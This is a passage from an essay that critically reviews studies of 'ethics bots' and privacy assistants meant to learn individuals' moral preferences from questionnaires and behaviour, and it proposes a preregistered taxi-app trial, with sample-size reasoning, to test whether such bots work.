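Alfieri and colleagues report that a statistical test correctly classified 98.1% of the students. The test used each student's seven scores to work out which group the student was in, but the clustering program had formed the groups from those same scores. This is like dividing a class into tall and short pupils, then using each pupil's height to work out which group he was in. The figure therefore does not measure how accurately an early ethics bot could predict conduct.

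The researchers tested whether the profiles predicted behavior by asking the same students how often they did certain things online. Three questions were about violating other people's privacy, such as using a friend's photo without permission, three were about infringing copyright, and four were about caution, such as reading a website's privacy policy before signing up. The opportunists reported more violations and infringements and less caution.

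These differences are real but small. By the study's statistics, a student's group accounts for about 8% of the variation in privacy violations, 9% in copyright infringement and 2% in caution. If you picked one student at random from each group, the opportunist would report more privacy violations than the virtuous student about two times in three, compared with one in two if the profiles were useless. The virtuous student would report more caution about 58% of the time.

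The true connection may be stronger than it looks, because three or four questions measure a habit only roughly. But it may also be weaker, because all the data come from one anonymous questionnaire and nobody observed what the students did. A student who likes to make a good impression would claim to be honest on one page and deny stealing software on the next, which would inflate the connection between the two.

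The researchers also tried four groups to match an existing theory about moral outlooks, adding a "legalist" and a "sensible" profile. On privacy violations, the opportunists still stood out, but the other three groups didn't differ from each other, so the extra profiles gave a bot no useful information.

### From types of people to dispositions

The project soon abandoned this questionnaire. In *Ethical Preferences in the Digital World*, Alfieri, Donati and colleagues (2023) attributed this mainly to its "poor predictive powers", and concluded that labels such as "idealistic" and "Machiavellian" were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting how someone would act. They deserve credit for saying so when they could have publicised the 98.1% figure instead.

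Their replacement was the set of thirteen scenarios that includes the post office. In a first trial, 122 people began the questionnaire and 88 finished it, taking 26 minutes on average. On the scenarios for which the paper gives figures, most people gave the same answer. Of the 88, 83 said they would not use a trick to raise their exam grades online, even with little risk of getting caught. Only ten would give money to Wikipedia, and 76 would not take ripe fruit from an open private park. A program that always guessed the more popular answer would be right about 94%, 89% and 86% of the time on these three scenarios.

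Either people differ less about such things than one might think, or some didn't accurately say what they would do. A revealed-preference bot would use the grades rather than what people said.

*Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world* (Donati, Gozzano and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate model from the project. It treats a person's moral preferences as dispositions, which are tendencies that show in the right circumstances, as a glass's fragility does when someone drops it. The model describes a situation by a list of statements that are true or false, such as "private property" and "no one observing". It then gives each available action four scores from 1 to 5, for its consequences for others, its consequences for oneself, its fit with social norms and its fit with personal experience. A disposition records which of the scored actions the person chooses in that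 situation.

In 2024, Donati and colleagues had simply assumed that some procedure could check whether a person's answer made sense given her reasons. The new model supplies one. The user gives her own four scores to explain her choice, and the program compares them with the designers' scores for that action:

similarity = sum of the smaller scores / sum of the larger scores

Suppose the designers score taking a fruit from the park as (1, 4, 1, 3), and a user who would take one scores her reasons as (1, 5, 1, 5). The smaller scores in each pair add up to 9 and the larger to 12, so the similarity is 9/12, or 0.75. If the designers set the threshold at 0.7, the program accepts her answer and records a disposition.

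The harder step is applying a recorded disposition to a new situation. Donati and colleagues want the user's digital assistant to decide, for example, whether to swap her place in an electronic queue with a person in a wheelchair. They don't commit to a method for situations the program hasn't encountered. The assistant might do nothing, choose at random, or look for the recorded disposition whose situation and actions are closest to the new ones.

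The paper's illustrative scores show how sensitive the last option could be to small changes in scoring. Helping the clerk at the post office is (5, 2, 4, 1), swapping places is (4, 4, 4, 5) and not swapping is (4, 4, 2, 2). By the formula above, swapping has a similarity of 11/18, or 0.61, to helping the clerk, and not swapping has a similarity of 9/15, or 0.60. So someone who helped the clerk would give up her place. If the designers had scored not swapping 3 instead of 2 for fit with social norms, its similarity would rise to 0.67 and she would keep her place, even though her own values were the same.

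Donati and colleagues also assume that people are consistent in similar scenarios. They grant that this could be false, but adopt it "lacking evidence to the contrary". Hartshorne and May's findings on schoolchildren are such evidence, at least if two chances to be dishonest count as similar. Under their model, a helpful person acts selfishly only when something interferes with her natural disposition. That may often be correct, but if every exception counts as interference, no amount of selfishness would show that she wasn't helpful after all.

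The paper contains no data, so the model is still untested. For future work, its designers suggest using inductive logic programming, the technique behind the Andersons' medical program, to have a program learn from examples how to apply dispositions.

### Three types of people, or one large remainder

The Etzionis expected privacy to be easier than fairness, because people fall into three types. Alan Westin, an American legal scholar who ran a long series of privacy surveys, had divided the public into privacy fundamentalists, pragmatists and the unconcerned. In one widely used version, people said whether they agreed that consumers had lost control of their personal information, that most businesses handled it properly, and that existing laws gave reasonable protection. Those who gave the worried answer to all three were fundamentalists, those who gave the relaxed answer to all three were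 unconcerned, and everyone else was a pragmatist.

The survey's three questions have two possible answers each, which allows eight patterns of answers. One pattern classifies a respondent as a fundamentalist, one as unconcerned, and the other six as a pragmatist. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would therefore be classified as a pragmatist three times out of four. None of the questions covered whether respondents weigh the drawbacks before sharing their data, though the label "pragmatist" suggests that they do.

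In a related criticism, Chris Hoofnagle and Jennifer Urban found that many people believe they have more protection than they do, because they don't know what companies are allowed to do with their data. If a man shares his location because he wrongly thinks the law forbids the company to sell it, he hasn't made a bargain, and a bot that copied his choice would repeat his mistake. In 2014 Allison Woodruff and colleagues surveyed 884 people and found no correlation between Westin's types and what people said they would do in situations involving their privacy.

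A group from Exosoul tried to rescue the three types by deriving them from people's detailed answers. *Leveraging Privacy Profiles to Empower Users in the Digital Society* (Di Ruscio, Inverardi and colleagues, 2022) used data from an earlier study of a fitness app, in which participants had answered questions, tried a simulator and placed themselves in one of four privacy categories. A neural network given their detailed preferences predicted their chosen category poorly, always scoring below 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers found out why when they compared the users. For 96.2% of them, someone with very similar preferences had chosen a different category.

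This supports the Etzionis' distrust of what people say about themselves. When Di Ruscio and colleagues ignored the self-descriptions and let a clustering program form three groups, the network's scores rose to between 0.76 and 0.85. But these scores, like Exosoul's 98.1%, measure how well the network recovered groups that another program had formed from people's preferences.

They then built a recommender called PisaRec, which is a better test because it has to predict actual settings. For each user, it finds the members of the same group with the most similar known settings and recommends their other settings. With a tenth of a user's settings as input, at most 70% of its suggestions matched what the user had chosen. With half of them, the best figure was 85%. The paper doesn't compare this with suggesting the most popular settings to everyone, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy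 comes from personalization. Still, accuracy would have risen much less with the extra settings if most of a user's choices could be predicted from which of the three groups they belonged to.

### Privacy assistants on real phones

Privacy assistants have nonetheless got further than anything else of this kind. In 2016 Bin Liu and colleagues tested one with 72 people on their own Android phones. It asked each person a few questions, assigned them a profile, and recommended which apps should have access to data such as contacts and location. People adopted 78.7% of the recommendations. The assistant then reminded them daily to review their settings, and they reversed only 5.1% of the recommendations they had adopted. Some may have accepted whatever the assistant suggested, as people do with defaults, but the reminders make this less likely.

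Primal Wijesekera and colleagues came closer to the Etzionis' idea in 2017 with a study of 131 people, because their program learned from what people did with their phones as well as from their answers to occasional prompts. Android usually asked the user the first time an app requested access to something, then applied that answer to every later request. But someone may be happy to share her location with a map app while she is using it and unhappy to share it when the app requests it at midnight. The new program took account of the circumstances and was right 96.8% of the time, making about a quarter as many errors as the usual method. The following year, the researchers built a program of this kind into Android, and 37 people used phones that ran it.

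The program observes its owner, infers what she would want, and instructs her phone to allow or refuse a request, asking her only when it is unsure. The Etzionis count privacy among the preferences a bot should learn, so the program has a good claim to be a simple ethics bot, and a better claim than the thermostat. But like the thermostat, it acts only in the narrow area where it learns. It does not show whether someone who guards her own contacts would want her car's cameras to stop filming the neighbours.

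### Robots with profiles

Some recent robots act on moral profiles, though the profiles don't come from conduct. The robot in *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* guides people around places such as shopping malls. In the main example, it is taking Alice and her small child to the bathroom when Bob, who is elderly, asks the way to the pharmacy. Alice and Bob have both used an app to rank from 1 to 5 how much precedence different kinds of people should get. Bob gives 5 to people with a small child, 4 to the elderly and 3 to people in a hurry.

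The robot negotiates on behalf of both people. It takes one person's claim, reveals one fact about that person at a time, and scores it by the other person's ranking. If it starts with the fact about Alice's child, Bob's ranking gives her 5 points and him 4, so the robot carries on with Alice. If neither person's ranking puts the other first, the robot falls back on a rule such as first come, first served. In simulation, it reached its decisions within 1.5 seconds.

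People lose by their own standards, which is a nice feature. Adding up the points is cruder. Alice gives 5 points to people with health conditions and 3 each to people in a hurry and people who are anxious in crowds. A hurried person who is anxious in crowds therefore gets 6 points and beats someone who is ill, although Alice put illness at the top. She may not have meant that, and the robot can't find out by watching her, because it keeps no personal information after the encounter, to protect her privacy. Its designers mention learning profiles from feedback as one possibility, but in the example people supply their own.

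Other work from the same circle describes what is missing. *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* (2024) proposes that software could take a robot's mission and people's ethical preferences and automatically generate a controller to mediate between them. That would handle the instructions, but only if the preferences were already known. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) point out that such preferences are rarely fully known or stable, and they want designers to specify how a machine should acquire and revise them rather than fix them in advance. They say that methods for handling changing values while a machine is running are largely unexplored.

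In *RobotEQ 3.0*, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) tested whether a profile helps a program predict what a particular person wants from a robot. Ten people, chosen from twenty to be as different as possible, answered 78 questions on topics such as personality, empathy and trust in robots. Each person then looked at 1,800 scenes and picked the actions they preferred from five reasonable options in each. AI models predicted these choices with and without the profiles. Their scores averaged how closely the predicted set of actions matched the person's and how often it included at least one of the person's choices. With profiles, the score of one of the best models rose from 64.1% to 73.9%, and other models gained up to 17 percentage points.

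These gains are hard to interpret. The researchers tried several versions of each profile and reported whichever worked best for each person and model, which makes the gains look larger than a user would get. The measure can also reward picking more actions. People picked 2.24 of the five actions on average, so a program that picked all five every time would always include one of theirs. It would score between 77% and 81%, higher than the models' best scores, without any information about the person. Part of the gain could therefore have come from models picking more actions when they had a profile, rather than from understanding the person better.

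The models in *RobotEQ 3.0* only make predictions, and their profiles come from a questionnaire. Of the systems described here, only the phone permission program turns a user's conduct into instructions, and it deals only with privacy. The abilities exist separately. *Value Faces* interprets people's digital traces, and commercial assistants such as ChatGPT can remember past conversations and carry out tasks on websites. Donati and colleagues would like an assistant that buys its user a train ticket and adds a carbon offset if she would want to pay for it. An assistant could easily do this today if she told it to, but none of these systems has been shown to be able to infer that preference from her recycled paper.

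## What evidence would settle the question

One test would be to give a program a record of how a person lives, have it make her decisions in an area where it has never seen her act, and then ask what she thinks of the result. Nobody has done this yet. The Etzionis wanted to settle the question by building more bots, but they set no standard for success. Unless both sides agree on one beforehand, builders can call almost any bot a success and sceptics can dismiss it as no more than a thermostat.

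### A test for each requirement

Each of the four requirements needs its own test.

| Requirement | What the bot may see | What it must do | Comparison | Counts for | Counts against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict moral choices | Her earlier choices of the same kind | Predict her next ones, on questions that divide people | Majority answer; a model from demographics; her own repeated answers | It beats the first two and comes near the third | It never beats the majority answer, however many choices it sees |
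| Read them from conduct | Purchases, journeys and donations, but no questionnaires | Predict later conduct in the same areas | The same, plus a program trained on what she says | It beats the demographic model | Her conduct adds nothing to her age, income and address |
| Carry them over | Conduct in one area only | Predict choices in another area | The same, plus a close relative | It beats the demographic model and matches the relative | It does no better than the demographic model until it sees choices of the new kind |
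| Be endorsed on reflection | Everything it has used so far | Instruct a device, then face a blind review | Decoy instructions, such as those of a stranger's bot | She approves its instructions clearly more often than the decoys | She approves both about equally |

A bot may infer from a woman's purchases that she is about thirty, earns well and lives in a city. If people like her tend to pay extra for electric cars, the bot can beat the majority answer without having learned anything about her values. A second program, the demographic model, should therefore predict her choices from her age, income and address alone, and the bot has to beat that program too.

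The accuracy ceiling for a bot that predicts a person's answers is how often she gives the same answer when asked again. Suppose that ceiling is 86%, a demographic model is right 64% of the time, and the bot is right 75% of the time. The bot has then closed 11 of the 22 points between the demographic model and the ceiling, or half the gap, which is more informative than the 75% alone.

A relative's accuracy is a more practical standard, and not a very high one, since relatives were right about patients' wishes only 68% of the time. If a bot predicts a woman's choices as well as her husband does, it is hard to argue that machines can't do this as well as people, although she might not want either of them to decide for her.

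The owner's own forecast is harder to beat. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, studied members of the film website MovieLens who had forecast their ratings of films they hadn't seen. In 551 cases the member rated the film at least a day later. The members' forecasts had a correlation of 0.69 with these ratings, compared with 0.34 for the website's recommender and 0.54 to 0.59 for stronger ones that the researchers trained. A bot may well be less accurate than its owner too. It could still be useful, because she won't want to forecast every decision her machines might face. MovieLens members ignored 98.8% of the prompts for a forecast.

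Chen and colleagues also found that a weak baseline can easily mislead. When their trained recommenders lacked the members' latest ratings, the recommenders looked worse than they were, and the members' lead in ranking films looked larger. The builders of an ethics bot have an interest in weak baselines, so someone else should probably build the baselines.

### From the supermarket to the taxi

Taxis could stand in for driverless cars in a full trial, because passengers face some of the same small moral choices. The trial could go like this:

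1. Researchers recruit people who will share last year's card payments, supermarket receipts and heating records. The records date from before anyone knew about the trial, so they show candid conduct. The researchers delete everything to do with travel.
2. Each participant gets $300 to spend in a taxi app and keeps whatever is left. On each trip the app offers a choice, such as paying $2 more for an electric car, or waiting six minutes so that a passenger in a wheelchair can go first. The other passenger is real, and has to wait if the participant refuses.
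3. Before the first trip, the researchers freeze the bot and lodge its predictions with an outside registry. They also lodge the predictions of the demographic model and of a close relative, and the majority answers of a separate group of people who have already made the same choices. The file states how they will score the predictions and what result would count as success.
4. Over three months, each participant makes twenty different choices and later faces five of them again, which gives a rough accuracy ceiling. The app chooses the order at random, and participants see no predictions.
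5. The researchers score all the predictions on the same choices. They then show the bot five of each person's taxi choices and have it predict the other fifteen afresh.
6. For another month the bot makes the choices for a random half of the participants, who can override it. The rest go on choosing for themselves.
7. Three months later, everyone reviews a set of taxi decisions without knowing where they came from.

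The fifth step helps explain a poor result. If the bot does no better than the demographic model at first but does well after seeing five taxi choices, it can learn from conduct but can't carry preferences from shopping to travel. If it still does badly, the program may be too weak, and we learn little from the trial about whether values carry over.

The app must not let people skip the awkward choices. MovieLens members stated 26,020 expectations, but very few of these led to a usable rating, partly because people mostly rate films they have chosen to watch. If selfish participants avoided the question about the wheelchair, the bot would be tested mainly on considerate participants.

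Participants will still know that researchers can see their taxi choices, and some will be more patient than usual. The bot would then look worse than it is, since it learned from how they behave when nobody is studying them.

### How many decisions the trial needs

Suppose the majority answer is right about 75% of the taxi choices, and the researchers want to be able to tell this from a bot that is right 80% of the time. If they tested the bot on one set of decisions and the majority answer on another, each set would need

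*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.80 − 0.75)² ≈ 1,090 decisions

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, the researchers would wrongly report a difference one time in twenty. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The whole trial would need about 2,180 decisions.

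The taxi trial needs fewer decisions because it tests the bot and the majority answer on the same ones. Only decisions that one gets right and the other gets wrong help to distinguish them. If only the bot is right on 10% of the decisions and only the majority answer is right on 5%, around 470 decisions are enough. If their mistakes are unrelated, those shares become 20% and 15%, and the trial needs about 1,100 decisions, which is still half the total needed with separate sets.

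These figures treat every decision as a fresh piece of evidence, but twenty decisions by one woman are not twenty independent pieces of evidence. If the bot has misread her, it will probably be wrong about several of them. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the count by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of decisions per person and *ρ* measures how similar the bot's advantage is across one person's decisions. With twenty decisions each and a *ρ* of 0.1, the 470 decisions become about 1,360, from 68 people. With a hundred decisions each, the trial would still need about 51 people, and no number of decisions per person could bring this below 47.

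Many more people would have to start the study than are needed at the end. Keswani and colleagues report that only 132 of the 1,410 participants in the larger kidney study completed all five sessions with valid answers, though it lasted only two weeks. People who stay for most of a year may also be unusually conscientious, which could make them easier to predict.

Researchers could instead study one woman over 470 decisions. They would learn only whether the bot works for her, but a single working bot is enough to refute the claim that nobody can build one. They would have to choose her in advance, because if they tested seventy people separately and the bots were no better than the majority answer, one or two bots would probably seem to beat it by luck.

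Detecting a five-point advantage is also a modest result, because a bot that is right 80% of the time still gives the wrong instruction on one trip in five.

### Asking the owner without leading her

Showing the owner what the bot did and asking whether she approves is an unreliable way to measure endorsement, because people will approve of almost anything they take to be their own view. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people walking through a park to rate moral statements, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email. They then used a hidden slip of paper to reverse the meaning of two statements and asked people to explain their ratings. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one reversed opinion as their own, and many argued for it. Even when people had marked the very end of the scale, they missed the reversal 31.4% of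 the time.

The owner's approval of her bot's instructions means little unless we know how often she would have approved of different ones. The review should mix her bot's instructions with decoys from a stranger's bot, using only trips on which the two bots disagree. If she approves 80% of her bot's instructions and 55% of the decoys, the 25-point difference is evidence of endorsement, but the 80% alone is not. Wojtowicz and colleagues similarly asked people to rate predictions, mostly in cases where two competing models of the person gave different answers.

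She should also say what she would want before she sees any instruction. As Chen and colleagues note, earlier experiments found that when a website shows people a predicted rating, their own ratings move towards it. The review should also hide who or what produced each instruction. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) had people judge moral decisions and justifications from humans and from older language models. Participants agreed less with those they believed came from a machine, whether or not they were right about the source.

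A participant's approval of her bot doesn't help settle the question if a month with it has changed what she wants, so only half the participants get one. Suppose both groups were equally willing at the start to wait for the wheelchair passenger. If the people with bots have since moved towards what their bots do and the others haven't changed, some of the approval is due to the bots.

Corrections need a similar check, because owners may prefer a corrected account even if it is no more accurate, as happened with films. An owner should be free to correct her bot, but the researchers should then test the corrected and uncorrected versions on new decisions that she hasn't discussed with either.

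The researchers can also ask a woman for her reasons, which may help to distinguish a change of mind from a passing mood but can also mislead. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants named urgency as the main factor in whether they wanted AI help with an email, yet urgency didn't predict their choices at all. If the woman says she refused to wait because she was late, the researchers can check whether she waits when she isn't late.

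The review should also cover patterns across decisions. The driver who unknowingly stops almost only for white hitchhikers might approve of each stop on its own and discover the problem only when someone shows him all thirty together.

### When failure would be informative

A bot could fail the taxi trial merely because its builders were short of data or ideas. A failure would be more informative if it persisted with more data and larger models. Suppose the bot is right 66% of the time with three months of shopping records, 70% with a year and 71% with three years, and a model ten times larger is still right 71% of the time. If the ceiling is 86%, something other than the amount of data or computing power is limiting the bot's accuracy.

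When a program stops improving, its design could still be the cause. When Wojtowicz and colleagues gave their programs more of a person's choices, the version built on random mixtures of numbers stopped improving, while the one built on ten themes kept improving on the same choices. Anyone who had tried only the random mixtures might have concluded there was nothing more to learn. The sceptics' case would be much stronger if several teams with quite different programs all stopped improving at about the same level, especially if the programs were wrong about the same decisions and some of the teams had expected to succeed.

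Researchers could then give the shopping records to people and ask them to predict the taxi choices. If thoughtful readers also reach only 71%, the records probably don't contain the information a better machine would need. But if the readers reach 80% and no program can, that would support the philosophers who think machines lack some ability that people have. Chen and colleagues describe a similar test with films, a 2008 study in which active MovieLens members predicted another member's ratings from that member's profile. The recommender was more accurate on average, though some people beat it.

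The bot could also ask each owner a few questions about travel. If the answers raised its accuracy from 71% to 83%, the Etzionis' plan to rely on conduct would have failed, but a bot that asks questions would still look feasible.

An impossibility proof could make such trials unnecessary. It would have to describe accurately how people choose, and to cover bots that are allowed some mistakes, can ask questions and can use general knowledge about people. It would also have to be consistent with the fact that spouses can predict each other's choices to some extent. One way to meet this last requirement would be to identify something that a spouse observes and no program could obtain, but nobody has done so.

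### Moral Turing tests

In 2000, Allen and colleagues proposed a moral version of Turing's test, in which judges try to tell a machine's answers to moral questions from a person's. They saw that judges might identify the machine because its answers were too good, so they also suggested a comparative version, in which judges decide which answers are more moral.

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran both the comparative and the original test with 286 American adults. Each read ten pairs of short explanations of why an act was or wasn't wrong, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint to buy drugs. GPT-4 had written one explanation in each pair, and the other was among the best from a class of 68 undergraduates. Before the participants knew that a machine was involved, they rated GPT-4's explanations as more intelligent,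 fair and trustworthy, among other things, so it passed the comparative test. But after the researchers revealed that a machine had written half the explanations, 80.1% of participants correctly identified the machine's more than half the time, so GPT-4 failed the original test. The quality of its answers may have helped participants identify them, but about 70% also mentioned word choice and length.

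Garcia and colleagues found that people identified the source 64% of the time with an older model and 71% of the time with a more advanced one. The more advanced model was, if anything, easier to detect, so detection is an odd measure of moral ability.

Neither version of the moral Turing test would show that a program is an ethics bot, because a program could pass both with one set of opinions for everybody. An ethics bot has to give different instructions to two neighbours with different values. The judges also respond to how well an answer reads, and they have no correct answer to check it against. The taxi trial avoids both problems, because the taxi either waits for the wheelchair passenger or drives off, and its action can be checked against the owner's own choice.

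A personal version of the test would come closer to settling the question. A woman's sister could read two lists of twenty taxi choices, one by the woman and one by her bot, and try to say which is which. If she can't, that is mildly encouraging, though she may just not know what her sister does in taxis. Comparing the lists directly is a stricter test, because it shows exactly which choices the bot got wrong.

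### What the trial can't decide

A bot could pass every part of the taxi trial without understanding anything about morality. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told the university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026), "You can perform well but not understand." He and his co-authors distinguish moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that matter. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), Haas and colleagues call a related difficulty the facsimile problem, which is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments behind it.

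Researchers have begun to devise tests of competence. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) checks whether a model's choices fit a consistent ranking. A model that treats stealing as worse than lying, and lying as worse than breaking a promise, should also treat stealing as worse than breaking a promise. The researchers consider a consistent ranking necessary but not sufficient for this kind of moral competence. An ethics bot might have to fail this test if its owner's choices are circular.

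In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object that existing evaluations mostly check whether models match human judgements. This objection is fair for machines that are supposed to reason about ethics themselves, but an ethics bot is meant to match one person's judgements, so its builders don't need to know whether it understands why that person waits for the wheelchair passenger.

People who rely on an ethics bot need to know whether it will still be right when circumstances change, and May and his co-authors argue that competence is probably the best evidence of that. Builders can test this without settling what understanding is. They can alter a detail that should make no difference to the owner, such as the colour of the taxi, and then one that should, such as whether the wheelchair passenger is late for a hospital appointment. If the bot changes its prediction for the colour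 but not for the appointment, it will sooner or later make a bad mistake, whatever it scored in the trial.

Even a perfect score would leave other questions open. The trial can't show whether the owner's preferences are good or, if she changes her mind between spring and autumn, which view her bot should have followed. The stakes are also only a few dollars and a few minutes, because nobody could run such a trial on decisions like Adam's about his father. If the bot passed, its owner would have some reason to trust it with taxis, and perhaps with cleaner fuel, but she would still have no evidence about how it would decide whether to donate her organs.
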